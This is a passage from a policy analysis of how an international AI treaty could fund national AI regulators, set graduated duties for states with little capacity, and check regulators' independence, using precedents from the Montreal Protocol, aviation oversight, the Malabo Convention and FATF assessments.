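The regulator with 18 staff, at a full cost of $250,000 each, would spend $4.5 million a year on staff and $10 million on computing, for a total of $14.5 million. If it supervises four companies of very different sizes with combined revenue of $10 billion, the levy comes to 14.5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.145 percent of revenue.

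| Company | Revenue | Equal levy | Revenue-based levy | Revenue-based levy after A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 billion | $3.63 million | $8.70 million | None |
| B | $2.5 billion | $3.63 million | $3.63 million | $9.06 million |
| C | $1 billion | $3.63 million | $1.45 million | $3.63 million |
| D | $0.5 billion | $3.63 million | $0.73 million | $1.81 million |
| Total | $10 billion | $14.5 million | $14.5 million | $14.5 million |

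An equal levy limits each company's share of the regulator's income to a quarter, but it burdens small companies more. Company D would pay 0.73 percent of its revenue and Company A only 0.06 percent. A revenue-based levy charges every company the same rate, but the regulator would depend on Company A for 60 percent of its income.

If A leaves and the rate stays at 0.145 percent, the levy raises only $5.8 million. After paying its staff, the regulator would have $1.3 million left for computing instead of $10 million. It could keep its full budget by raising the rate to 0.36 percent, as in the last column, but B's bill would grow by $5.4 million and B might consider leaving too. Under an equal levy, the three remaining companies would each pay $4.83 million, a rise of one third. The regulator might have fewer models to test without A, but it would still need most of its computing power to test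 a single large model.

Company A is unlikely to leave over $8.7 million, but it might well leave, or threaten to, over a halted release that costs it hundreds of millions. Even if A said nothing about leaving, the regulator's staff would know that a strict decision could cost them most of their budget.

The simplest protection is for the state to pay the regulator the full $14.5 million at the start of each year and for the tax office to collect the levy afterwards. If A left, the treasury would bear the loss. The state's payment should come from a multi-year budget, since otherwise the finance minister could put pressure on the regulator in A's place. The treaty could also require a reserve equal to one year's costs. Building it over five years would add $2.9 million a year and raise the levy to 0.174 percent, which is still very little for the companies.

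A company should also still have to pay if it moves abroad. A state can charge any company that sells a frontier model in its market, wherever the company trains it, and a common minimum rate in the treaty would stop host states from competing to charge less. Revenue is an imperfect basis for the charge, because a developer could train a dangerous model for years before selling anything, and a large technology company could record its AI income as advertising or cloud services. A minimum charge for every company that trains a frontier model would address the first problem. The second requires accounting rules and a regulator with the right to inspect company accounts.

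The other parties would need to see these figures as well. The NRC already describes its financial resources in the Article 8 chapter of its report under the nuclear treaty. An AI treaty could ask for more detail, including each payer's share of the regulator's income.

### How the Montreal Protocol pays for ozone units

A levy raises almost nothing in a country with no developers. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-damaging chemicals, has funded national offices in such countries the longest. Its Multilateral Fund began work in 1991. According to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, the Fund has awarded $4.5 billion in grants and assisted 144 developing countries.

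Most of this money has helped factories and repair shops switch to safer chemicals. A small part goes to national ozone units, the government offices that manage the phase-out and report on it. The fund calls these grants "institutional strengthening" and has paid them since 1992.

Only developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person can receive money from the fund. Richer members contribute on the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. A committee of seven developing and seven developed countries approves the grants, so donors cannot decide alone.

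The amounts are modest. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which gives the treaty's members expert advice, estimated in its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) that the units would need $44.9 million for 2027 to 2029, an average of about $104,000 a year for each of 144 countries. The smallest countries receive at least $60,000 a year, up from $42,500 before 2022 and $30,000 under a 2004 decision.

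Small countries need a minimum of this kind because some costs barely depend on size. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel examined plans for reducing another group of chemicals in one country at each of seven funding levels. Basic work such as writing rules and setting up import licensing cost between about $60,000 and $120,000 in all seven. For countries in the middle of the range, this took around 60 percent of the grant, which left little for training technicians. One country per level is a small sample, but an AI treaty that paid states in proportion to the size of their AI industries would probably have the same problem.

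The conditions have been simple enough for outsiders to check. Early on, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the fund's committee asked that these projects provide for the data reports the treaty requires. To receive the higher minimum introduced in 2004, a country had to assign a full-time officer to manage the unit and have a licensing system for imports. To renew its grant, a country submits a final report on the old one with its request, on the Multilateral Fund's form. Since 2022 each renewal has lasted three years instead of two, and the committee must review the funding levels again by 2029.

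Multi-year funding has not stopped donors from cutting their contributions to the fund. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the treaty's members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, and it describes this support as adequate. Experts had estimated the need at between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion. Of the $695 million, $360 million is new money, down from $525.6 million for the previous three years, and the rest is left over from earlier periods. The ozone units' estimated needs come to less than 7 percent of the total, so the fund could set aside money for them, but they have to compete with much larger projects.

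### What happened when the grants ended

Former communist countries that did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund received help from a separate international fund, the Global Environment Facility (GEF). It allocated nearly $183 million to 18 of them from the early 1990s. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage each chemical does, fell from about 21,000 tonnes in 1996 to 1,665 tonnes in 2007.

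The offices did not last as well as the factories' new equipment. The GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Annual Report on Impact* (2009) found that in some countries the ozone units stopped functioning after the support ended. Russia and Ukraine had no unit at the time of the evaluation. Outside the European Union, many governments did not update their laws after the projects, and illegal trade in the chemicals threatened to undo some of the progress. Losing the units mattered because governments' capacity to manage, monitor and enforce the phase-out was one of two elements critical to success, according to the Office's fuller *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2010).

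Countries that joined the EU did better, and all of them kept updating their laws. Membership gave them a continuing legal duty and institutions to enforce it, which the others lacked once the grants stopped. But the countries that joined were also richer on average and had stronger administrations, so their better record does not prove that legal duties can replace money.

Donors sometimes had to fund the same countries again. The UN Environment Evaluation Office's *Terminal evaluation of the UNEP GEF project* (2014) covers a further grant from 2009 to 2011 for Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, because these countries still had trouble sustaining the phase-out and meeting their reporting duties.

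The Multilateral Fund has not yet faced this test on a large scale, because it has kept paying for its units for more than 30 years. The Ozone Secretariat's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012) recommended considering whether that money would remain available, especially for countries that use only small amounts of the controlled chemicals. It also suggested the fund as a model for other environmental treaties.

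### An international fund for AI regulators

Several features of the ozone arrangement would suit AI. An AI fund could pay for a named office, guarantee small states a minimum and renew grants every three years. It could ask for a full-time officer, a law that lets the office receive incident reports, and a published account of its spending. Donors and recipients could govern the fund jointly.

However, the $60,000 ozone minimum would cover only about a quarter of the $250,000 used above for one specialist. Salaries are lower in most recipient countries, but people who can test AI models can often work for foreign companies. An ozone-sized grant could support an officer who handles warnings and decides which models need attention. A shared or regional body, or another state's regulator, would have to do the testing.

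If 60 states each received $250,000 a year, the fund would need $15 million a year for grants. Rich states could contribute on the UN scale, as they do for ozone, but the November 2026 agreement shows the danger of relying on what donors will offer. Host states have a particular reason to pay, since their companies create much of the risk and earn most of the revenue. If frontier developers earned $100 billion a year in total, a surcharge of 0.015 percent would raise the full $15 million and increase the levy in the example above from 0.145 to 0.160 percent. Host governments should collect the surcharge and pass it to the fund, so that no developer can choose which foreign regulators to support.

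Host governments, especially those of the United States and China, may refuse to send money abroad for this purpose. Other rich states could afford $15 million without them, but a fund with so few donors would be more exposed to a change of government in any one donor state.

The risk of closure is greater for AI than for ozone. An ozone unit's work shrinks as the chemicals disappear, while an AI office will be needed for as long as companies release new models. The treaty should therefore require each recipient to create the office by law, give it a line in the national budget and gradually take over the cost. For a post that costs $250,000, the grant could fall by $50,000 at each three-year renewal, and the state would pay the full cost after 15 years. The poorest states might never manage this, and it would be more honest to plan permanent support for them than to announce an end date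 and let the office close. Donors that want to withdraw should give at least three years' notice, which gives the government time to find the money or arrange for another state's regulator to take over.

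## Arrangements for states with little capacity

Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants, and no grant would let its government hire and keep a team that can test frontier models. Many larger countries also lack the specialists, money or institutions to supervise advanced AI alone. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, governments have created or proposed 31 bodies specifically for AI. Only four have enforcement powers, and one of those is only proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

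States without a frontier developer matter to the treaty. A company could train a model in a rented data centre in Malaysia, a bank in Nairobi could let an American AI agent approve payments, and a developer that disliked its regulator could look for a more lenient government. But not all of these states need the kind of regulator the United States needs, and most could not staff one.

### Three levels of duty

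An AI treaty could tie each state's duties to the AI that companies build, run or sell on its territory. Three levels of duties would cover most cases.

| Level | Trigger | Minimum institution |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Joining the treaty | A full-time officer in an existing regulator, with legal power to receive incident reports, demand information and suspend a model's use in the country |
| Intermediate | A data centre that could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, or a frontier model that controls part of a vital service such as the power grid | An agency whose inspectors can enter data centres and find out who is training what, with a standing agreement for a laboratory to test models |
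| Full | A company based in the state trains, or plans to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A regulator with all eight powers listed earlier, permanent testers and the strongest separation from promoters |

California and South Korea already use 10^26 operations in their AI laws, while the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic rate for training on Nvidia's H100, the number of chips a data centre needs to reach the trigger is

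10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 29,000.

The treaty should set its computing threshold in operations rather than number of chips, because fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the same capacity. It should also treat linked sites as one, because a company could spread a training run over several smaller data centres.

The levels in the table above depend on exposure rather than income, unlike the old labour-inspection benchmarks. A poor state would need inspectors if it hosted a huge data centre, while a rich state with no AI industry might need only one officer.

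A data centre usually takes a year or more to build, so a government has time to set up the agency before the site opens. A developer can move its headquarters much faster, so the regulator in its old home state should keep supervising it until the new state's regulator passes a capability test like the one described above. The treaty body should decide when a state changes level, since a government competing for investment would have a reason to delay it.

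The basic officer could work at a central bank or telecoms regulator that companies already take seriously. For instance, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance on AI in 2026 that is not formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. But Schwab and colleagues point out that such a regulator has authority only over the firms it licenses, and often only over harms that its existing rules cover. For example, a duty to report fraud does not apply when a model fails without causing fraud. The officer therefore needs a short law covering any company that offers a frontier model in the country.

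Government purchasing can also help. Japan's government, under its 2026 procurement guideline, asks AI suppliers for evidence about their systems, and a small state could ask a developer for its safety tests before a ministry buys the model. A developer might give up a very small market, so neighbouring states would do better to ask together.

### Ways to share the work

Neighbouring states with similar laws could create a regional regulator that inspects data centres and issues orders in all of them. This offers the largest savings but requires the most legislation, because each parliament has to give the regulator power over companies.

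A state could instead delegate a task to another state. Under Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention, the main aviation treaty, the country where an aircraft is registered can transfer certain safety duties to the country whose airline operates it, and is then no longer responsible for them. Similarly, Rwanda could ask the American regulator to inspect an American company's data centre in Kigali. But the American government would gain from the company's success, so Rwanda would be relying on a regulator with the conflict of interest that the AI treaty is meant to control.

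Recognising foreign test results is the cheapest option because it avoids repeating an expensive assessment of a model that is the same everywhere. However, a test in English may miss failures in Swahili, and a local company may have changed the model since the test. The officer should be able to see the full results and ask for a further test where local use differs from what was tested.

A shared pool of experts would let a state borrow a biologist or security engineer for a few weeks. According to Marcelin, the EU's scientific panel, which supports the AI Office, can also advise national market surveillance authorities on request. In a serious incident, every state would want the same people at once, so the treaty would need to set priorities in advance.

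Training partnerships take the longest to produce results. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, has published a plan for helping small Pacific island states. ICAO (2026) recommends on-the-job training, mentoring and follow-up visits over stand-alone courses, along with travel money and enough notice for states to budget. It also warns donors against overwhelming these states with uncoordinated help. For example, if five donors each invited a country's only AI officer to a week-long course, the country would have no one to read incident reports during those five weeks.

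### What states delegate in aviation

The Chicago Convention gives every state safety duties, however few aircraft the state has. Small states have shared this work for decades. ICAO's *Strengthening Regional Cooperation Initiatives for Safety Oversight* (2022) counts more than 160 states that take part, directly or indirectly, in a regional arrangement, though it adds that some of these bodies lack money, staff and the necessary legal framework.

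Ratajczyk (2014), in *Regional aviation safety organisations*, sorts regional safety bodies by how much their members delegate to them. Where members delegate least, the regional body lends inspectors to a national authority. Inspectors from the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO), for instance, count as officers of the state they are working for, and that state decides whether to issue the certificate.

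In a stronger form, the regional body does all the technical work and sends each state a recommendation. Europe's former Joint Aviation Authorities handled the certification of aircraft designs this way. Each state could still add its own requirements, and manufacturers needed a separate approval from each state. These drawbacks helped persuade the EU to create the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which issues the certificates itself. Only three regional bodies had that power in early 2014.

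A regional body that can only make recommendations would work well for routine AI assessments, since several states could use one report. It would be too slow to halt a dangerous release, because the developer could carry on with the release in every country that had not yet acted. Members should let the regional body order a temporary halt and give the company a quick appeal to a court. Ratajczyk also argues for independent judicial review wherever a regional body can refuse a certificate.

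None of the 14 bodies in Ratajczyk's study could make law. A regional AI regulator would therefore depend on its members to pass matching rules and keep them up to date.

States can also delegate the supervision of a single company to a shared regulator. Airbus builds aircraft in several countries, and France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom asked EASA to take over the approval of its production, although EU law did not require this. An AI developer with laboratories in several countries could likewise have one supervisor, which would prevent it from moving a risky test to the country with the least attentive regulator.

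Under the Chicago Convention, states remain ultimately responsible for safety even when a regional body issues the certificates. ICAO's *Report of the Technical Commission on Agenda Item 24* (2025) takes the same position on regional bodies that investigate accidents. An AI treaty should adopt this rule, because otherwise a government could discharge its duty by joining a regional body and then underfunding it. Under the rule, a state that delegates would still need at least one officer of its own who understands the regional body's work well enough to notice when it fails.

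### Results in the Caribbean and the Pacific

Six Eastern Caribbean states have gone furthest in sharing a regulator. Their joint authority, created in 2004, carries out almost all the functions of a national aviation regulator for each of them. MacPhail explains in a presentation on its history that the states share it because no single member could support an authority of its own.

The members also share its failures. In May 2020, the US aviation regulator lowered the safety rating of all of them, which stopped their airlines from starting new services to the United States (FAA, 2020). They still had that rating in April 2025. To regain the higher one, the shared authority needed more freedom from direct political influence, according to Antigua.news' *Antigua and Barbuda, OECS aims to regain top airport rating* (2024), and a year later the members were still working on the necessary laws.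 Pooling therefore spared small states the cost of separate regulators, but it did not protect the shared regulator from political influence, and the slowest parliament could delay the whole group. The authority's technical work seems to have improved, since an ICAO check in November 2023 found a significant rise in its score.

In the Pacific, the ten members of the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) have delegated much less. An eight-year reform of the office, funded by the World Bank, ended in 2022. PASO (2022) reported that participants called the reform an outstanding success, but the International Civil Aviation Organization's scores, which measure how much of a required safety system a state has in place, do not show such a success.

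| | 2019 study | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 11 Pacific island states audited | 36.79% | 36.73% |
| World average | 66.59% | 70.29% |

These averages cannot show whether PASO made its members safer. Only Fiji, Papua New Guinea and Tonga had a new audit in the period, and five of the 11 scores date from 2010 or earlier, so the table mostly compares old results with themselves. The individual scores that ICAO lists for 2025 average 38.5 percent, not 36.73.

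Papua New Guinea scored 81 percent and Fiji 76 percent, while the other nine states averaged about 30 percent. ICAO attributes the two high scores to a commitment to trained and competent staff at home. Papua New Guinea and Fiji are also the two most populous countries in the group, so their neighbours may be unable to copy them. Many of these neighbours have fewer than 15 people to cover every technical field in aviation safety and security.

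PASO is small too. By its own count, it delivered 568 days of regulatory oversight in 2024, about what three full-time inspectors could do in a year. It has no secure source of adequate funding, and a revised treaty that would strengthen it has not taken effect because too few states have ratified it. ICAO nevertheless sees a stronger PASO as the only practical option for most of the islands. Its plan would cost about $13 million up to 2030, including $8.2 million for training.

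ICAO decided against doing the islands' inspections itself because it also audits states' safety systems, and doing both would be a conflict of interest. An AI treaty body that judged national regulators would have the same conflict if it also acted as the regulator for low-capacity states, so a separate organisation should regulate for them.

### The EU's central supervisor for general-purpose models

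The EU has applied the strongest form of delegation to AI by making the Commission the only enforcer of its rules for general-purpose models, so a developer deals with one supervisor for its model instead of 27. A small member state such as Malta therefore does not need a laboratory for frontier models, though it still needs people who can check an AI product in a hospital.

Other regions could not easily copy this. The EU already had a court, a common budget and the power to pass laws that bind companies directly. The African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have much less authority over their members, so a regional AI regulator there would probably have to start by issuing recommendations. Central supervision also concentrates the risk of failure, because no national authority is responsible for catching a dangerous capability that the AI Office's safety unit misses.

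A regional body with little legal power could still combine incident reports across developers and countries, which no jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' sample does. Under every reporting rule they found, a single organisation reports on what it controls. If a model gave the same dangerous medical advice in Ghana, Togo and Benin, each country might record a single odd case. A regional office with two or three analysts could see the pattern and warn the developer's home regulator.

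States outside the EU can also make use of its powers. Iradukunda, whose work Schwab and colleagues review, suggests that a country with its own database of serious incidents share it with the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Withdrawing a model from that market would put some pressure on its developer everywhere. Iradukunda also warns that the better-resourced side in such partnerships sets the agenda and the methods.

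### The Malabo Convention's record

The African Union's Malabo Convention of 2014 is the closest precedent for requiring states with small budgets to have an independent regulator. It covers electronic commerce, cybersecurity and personal data, and requires each party to have an independent data protection authority. Members of the authority may not belong to the government, own shares in technology businesses or take instructions from anyone. The state must give the authority the staff, equipment and money it needs. As written, these rules are stricter than the nuclear convention's clause on regulators.

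Few states have accepted the convention. It took nine years to gather the 15 ratifications it needed and entered into force in June 2023 (Data Protection Africa, 2023). Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) counted 16 parties among the African Union's 55 members in October 2025. Youth Democracy Cohort (2026) gives a figure of 20, which may include later ratifications but is still little more than a third of the members.

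The duty to fund an authority does not seem to be the main reason many African states have not joined the Malabo Convention. Chatham House blames the convention's structure, because it combines subjects that African governments usually put in separate laws. Governments have also created many more authorities than the treaty required. According to WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026), the payments company Yellow Card counted 45 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with fully operational authorities. At least 19 of those authorities must be in states outside the convention. Kenya has had a data protection commissioner since 2020, but was only considering accession when Vellum's *Accession to the Malabo Convention and the Future of Data Governance* described its consultation.

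Ratification did not guarantee an authority either. Namibia and Mozambique had both ratified by the end of 2019, and five years later neither had a general data protection law. A law can also take years to put into practice. South Africa, which is not a party, passed its law in 2013, the regulator's first members took office in 2016, and companies did not have to comply fully until July 2021.

Some of the authorities clearly work. Nigeria's authority fined the television company MultiChoice about $500,000, and Uganda secured its first criminal conviction for misuse of personal data in July 2025. But "fully operational" is a company's description. A recent African declaration acknowledges that existing regulators are persistently short of funding and lack independence, technical capacity and tools, according to APA News' *Africa adopts five year roadmap for digital sovereignty*. Both accounts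 can be true, since an authority may win a few prominent cases and still be unable to inspect most companies.

The Malabo Convention sets no minimum budget for the authorities it requires and, unlike the ozone treaty, has no fund to help poorer members. Comparable figures for the authorities' budgets are hard to find. An AI treaty that copied Malabo's wording without adding funding would probably get similar results. An AI treaty should also separate the duty to have a regulator from any provisions on disputed subjects, such as surveillance or copyright, so that a government can accept the duty without accepting those provisions.

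African states are considering sharing some of the work. In February 2026, members of the Southern African Development Community discussed forming a bloc of data protection authorities, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly update on privacy in Africa* (2026). The aim was a stronger joint presence in international meetings, which is far less than a common regulator would provide.

### Whether lighter duties are fair

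Supporters of uniform duties argue that people in every country should have equal protection, since a faulty model can do as much damage in Lagos as in London. Malonza, whom Schwab and colleagues also cite, notes that the countries least equipped to detect AI failures are those that would find them hardest to absorb. Several governments also want more than light duties. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding AI bills outside the EU, with binding obligations on developers, although none of these bills had become law by the end of July 2026.

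Opponents reply that a poor state will either stay out of a demanding treaty or create an office with no staff. Governments in Asia have mostly chosen lighter methods even where they have the skills. Singapore and India publish ways of testing models and leave others to apply them. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that countries without a frontier developer can do little to constrain frontier development and should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. This fairly describes their bargaining power today, but a treaty could change it by giving them rights against the states where frontier developers are based.

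Another complaint is about who writes the rules. Okolo and Raji (2026) document how international AI governance sidelines the priorities of what they call the Global Majority, roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. For example, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention, five of them Latin American, but none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the negotiating committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final. If the same states settled the triggers for each level of duty, low-capacity states could reasonably see the triggers as designed for other states' convenience. The committee that revises the triggers should have seats for low-capacity states, as the ozone fund's committee does.

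Graduated duties seem better than uniform ones, if states with basic duties can get help when they need it. Recent offers don't guarantee that help. In September 2026, the President of Finland called for trusted evaluation in every region but promised no laboratory or money. Kenya belongs to an international network of government AI testing bodies, and in 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise in which members tested models in ten languages, including Swahili. The UK AI Security Institute provides its testing software for free. All of this is useful, but a government that suspects a model of causing harm still has to ask for a test as a favour.

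The treaty could give low-capacity states a right to request tests from well-equipped regulators, so that they need not rely on favours. If 60 such states could each request one test a year and five regulators shared the requests equally, each regulator would run 12 tests. Full assessments of 150 person-days would take each regulator 1,800 person-days a year, or nine extra staff, which host states might refuse to provide. Narrow tests of one suspected fault, at 20 person-days each, would take 240 person-days, or little more than one extra person. The requesting state should choose the question and receive all the results, and it should be able to send its request to a regulator outside the developer's home state.

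### Keeping lighter duties from creating havens

Shipping shows how a haven can develop. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the world's largest ship registers, although most of the ships' owners are based elsewhere. A company in Virginia runs the Marshall Islands register. Some of these registers now have good safety records, but others have competed by imposing few requirements on shipowners. Since 1982, groups of coastal states have responded by inspecting foreign ships in their ports and detaining dangerous ones.

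A frontier developer is harder to move than a ship's registration, because it needs engineers, electricity and many advanced chips. But it could put a subsidiary and a data centre in a lenient state while its managers stayed at home. The treaty should therefore attach the full duties to the state from which the company is controlled, as well as the state where it is registered. Parties could also bar the sale of a frontier model in their markets unless a regulator that meets the full standard has supervised its training. Developers would then gain little from a lenient regulator, so small states would be less able to attract them by having one.

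Denying market access does not restrain a company that keeps a model for its own use or publishes the weights for free. To cover those cases, the treaty would have to control the supply of chips, as Belfield proposes, by stopping exports to large data centres in any state that lacks the inspectors its level requires. That would hurt poor states that want a data centre for ordinary business, so they should be able to qualify by using a regional body's inspectors.

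## Checking the regulator and responding to failure

A treaty that stops chip exports to states without an adequate regulator needs someone to decide which regulators fall short. Governments already check each other's regulators in nuclear safety, aviation and finance. The least demanding method relies on a state's reports on itself, and the most demanding has outsiders visit and grade results. Under all of these methods, a regulator's laws are easier to check than its independence.

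### National reports and peer review

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, each party writes a national report before a review meeting, normally every three years. The IAEA advises that the regulator should prepare the report and involve licence holders. Other parties can post written questions until four months before the meeting, and the state should answer at least a month before it. Groups of countries then discuss each report in confidence and agree on a list of strengths and challenges. The IAEA publishes the national report within 90 days of the meeting unless the state objects.

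States take part very unevenly in the Convention on Nuclear Safety's reviews. According to the convention's summary, 13 of the 98 parties in April 2026 sent no report and 11 sent one late. Eleven did not attend, and another eight attended but gave no presentation. A third of the parties asked no written questions, but nearly 99 percent of the written questions were answered.

The main weakness is that regulators report on themselves. A regulator whose head can be dismissed by the government is unlikely to report government pressure, and the American report discussed earlier fits that expectation. Regulators also announce their own results. *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, by the Lithuanian nuclear regulator VATESI, reports that all participants agreed the country was properly fulfilling its obligations. That may well be true, but the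 review produces no grade that outsiders could compare with another country's. The parties themselves noticed that different groups used different methods to judge performance.

Peer review can't settle a dispute about facts. Russia has tried to report on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which it occupies in Ukraine. Britain argued in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that only Ukraine may report on the plant. The meeting's summary notes only that some parties disagreed. Peer review under an AI treaty could leave a similar dispute unresolved if two governments both claimed to supervise the same AI developer.

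This level of checking is probably enough for states with only the basic duty. It costs little, and everyone can see when a report is missing.

### Invited expert missions

The IAEA also sends teams to examine nuclear regulators, but only when a government invites them. The regulator first assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards. A team mostly from other countries' regulators then spends about two weeks reading documents, interviewing staff and watching inspectors at work. The team makes a recommendation where the country falls short of a standard, and a suggestion where it could do better. A follow-up team usually visits a few years later. EU law requires member states to invite such a review at least once every ten years.

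These teams can be blunt about independence. In 2015, one told India to establish its nuclear regulator in law as an independent body, separate from any organisation that could unduly influence its decisions. India gave the regulator statutory status only in December 2025. The team had identified the right problem but could not make the government act on it.

The host decides when to invite a team and can limit what it examines. Two weeks is too short to reconstruct many past decisions, and experts may hesitate to embarrass a regulator whose staff could later review the experts' own agencies. The 2007 mission to Japan missed how much influence the power companies had. An AI treaty could fix the date of each mission in advance and let the team choose which case files to read, so the host could not show it only the best ones.

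### Aviation audits with published scores

ICAO has audited 187 of its 193 member states since 1999, and it publishes the scores. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* describes the method. Auditors work through standard questions, 790 of them in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements", such as aviation law, qualified technical staff and the resolution of safety problems. If the state can't produce enough evidence that it complies, the answer counts as unsatisfactory until ICAO has verified a correction. The score is

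score = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100.

According to ICAO, the world average rose from about 62 percent in 2014 to 69 percent in 2025. States score much higher on their laws than on putting them into practice. At the end of 2024, they averaged 78 percent for aviation law but only 57 percent for resolving safety problems.

States average 73 percent on the ICAO element that covers institutions, staff and funding, but many easier questions raise that average, and the results on staff and money are worse. ICAO found that 45 percent of states do not ensure that their aviation authorities or accident investigators can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff. It also found that 35 percent have no effective mechanism for giving each safety authority enough money. Only 44 percent have an independent accident investigation authority.

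A published score can be badly out of date. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audit activities in 2025 and seven postponements. At that pace, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach every member once. It is considering an age limit for results but has not decided on one. Scores also change a lot between audits. Among states audited more than once over ten years, 50 results rose by an average of 21 points and 39 fell by an average of 15.

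The audits barely cover political pressure. The eight elements require guidance on conflicts of interest and recommend pay that keeps qualified staff, but they do not mention the dismissal of the regulator's head or instructions from ministers. An aviation regulator that followed all its minister's instructions could still score highly. Auditors also have to check whether a procedure is used in practice or exists only in a manual, and sometimes whether a document is forged. *Significant Safety Concerns in the Region* (2025), an ICAO paper for African states, lists forged documents among the problems that could lead to ICAO's most serious finding.

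### Grading results as well as laws

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, grades countries separately on their laws and their results. Assessors first compare a country's laws with 40 recommendations. They then visit for two weeks or more to judge 11 outcomes, including whether supervisors find and correct weak controls at banks. The country has to prove its results with statistics, case files and interviews, and the assessors give each outcome one of four grades from high to low. FATF members discuss the draft before publication.

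Countries' grades for their laws often differ widely from their grades for results. A FATF review in 2022 found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily put the recommendations into law, up from 36 percent ten years earlier, but results lagged far behind. For example, 52 percent had adequate laws and structures for finding out who really owns a company, while only 9 percent were effective at it.

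FATF assessors also examine one kind of independence directly. Each country must have a unit that receives banks' reports of suspicious payments and is free to decide what to analyse and whom to tell. Assessors of an AI regulator could similarly ask whether it can open a case and issue an order on its own authority, and when it last did so.

This approach is the most informative of the four, but it would be harder to use for AI. A financial supervisor handles hundreds of cases, while an AI regulator with four developers might make three or four serious decisions a year, so a single refusal staged for the assessors could distort the assessment. Assessors who rewarded a high number of halts would also encourage needless ones. A cycle of six years or more would miss several generations of models, so host states would need a shorter annual assessment.

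### Evidence of an AI regulator's independence

Most of the useful evidence already exists in personnel files, budget papers and draft decisions, but the treaty would have to give assessors a right to see it. Each kind of evidence can mislead, and a government that knows what assessors will collect can prepare for the assessment.

| Evidence | Warning sign | How it can mislead or be staged |
|---|---|---|
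| Departure of the regulator's head | The head leaves early, soon after halting a release | The reason may be illness, or ministers may arrange a "voluntary" resignation |
| Overruled decisions | A minister or president's office often reverses orders | There may be none because staff drop cases they expect to lose |
| Budget requested and granted | The government repeatedly grants much less | The regulator may inflate its request, or ministers may tell it what to ask for |
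| Vacancies | Testing posts stay empty for months | The government may abolish the posts or fill them with unqualified people |
| Pay gap | Developers offer several times the regulator's salaries | An average can hide very low pay for the scarcest specialists |
| Staff leaving for developers | Testers join companies whose models they assessed | A low number may mean that no developer wanted them |
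| Action against a national champion | The regulator has never refused a leading domestic company anything | The company may have complied, or may accept a small fine for show |

Budget figures are more reliable when checked against the workload calculation described earlier. If a regulator needs $14.5 million by that calculation, but asks for $20 million and receives $14.5 million, it has enough to do its work despite receiving only 73 percent of its request. If it asks for $10 million and receives all of it, it is still $4.5 million short. Vacancy rates need the same check, because a government can lower them by abolishing empty posts. A regulator with three of its 18 posts empty has a vacancy rate of 17 percent, and abolishing those three posts would reduce the rate to zero without adding anyone to test models.

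To find overruled decisions, assessors should compare drafts with final versions. They could pick ten files at random and note what the technical staff first recommended, who changed it and what reason they gave. This would catch some changes made without a formal overruling. It would miss cases where staff softened the first draft because they knew what the regulator's head wanted. Assessors should therefore also interview former employees in private. Some will have grievances, but the government should not choose whom the assessors meet.

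A regulator makes few decisions that can be used to test whether it favours its own country's companies, so what looks like bias may be chance. Suppose it assesses four domestic models and four foreign ones of similar quality, and halts two of the foreign ones. If it had picked the two models at random, both would have been foreign in 6 of the 28 possible pairs, or 21 percent of the time. Assessors would do better to compare how the regulator treated the same fault in a domestic and a foreign model.

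Assessors should put departures, budget decisions, ministerial meetings and major rulings on a single timeline, because the timing of events is often more informative than totals. Suppose the regulator halts a release in March, its head resigns in May and the successor lifts the halt in June. That sequence is much harder to explain innocently than any one of the events alone.

### Why an average can hide the worst failures

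If a regulator satisfies 30 of the 40 questions assessors ask, it scores 75 percent. That would be above average in aviation, but two very different regulators could get the same score.

| Element | Questions | Satisfied by Regulator A | Satisfied by Regulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | 10 | 10 (100%) | 8 (80%) |
| Staff and skill | 10 | 10 (100%) | 8 (80%) |
| Testing and enforcement | 8 | 8 (100%) | 6 (75%) |
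| Protection from dismissal | 6 | 1 (17%) | 4 (67%) |
| Budget | 6 | 1 (17%) | 4 (67%) |
| Total | 40 | 30 (75%) | 30 (75%) |

All ten of regulator A's failures concern dismissal and budget. Its testers are excellent, but a minister who dislikes their findings can remove the regulator's head and cut its budget. Regulator B has moderate faults in every area, but a minister would find it harder to stop.

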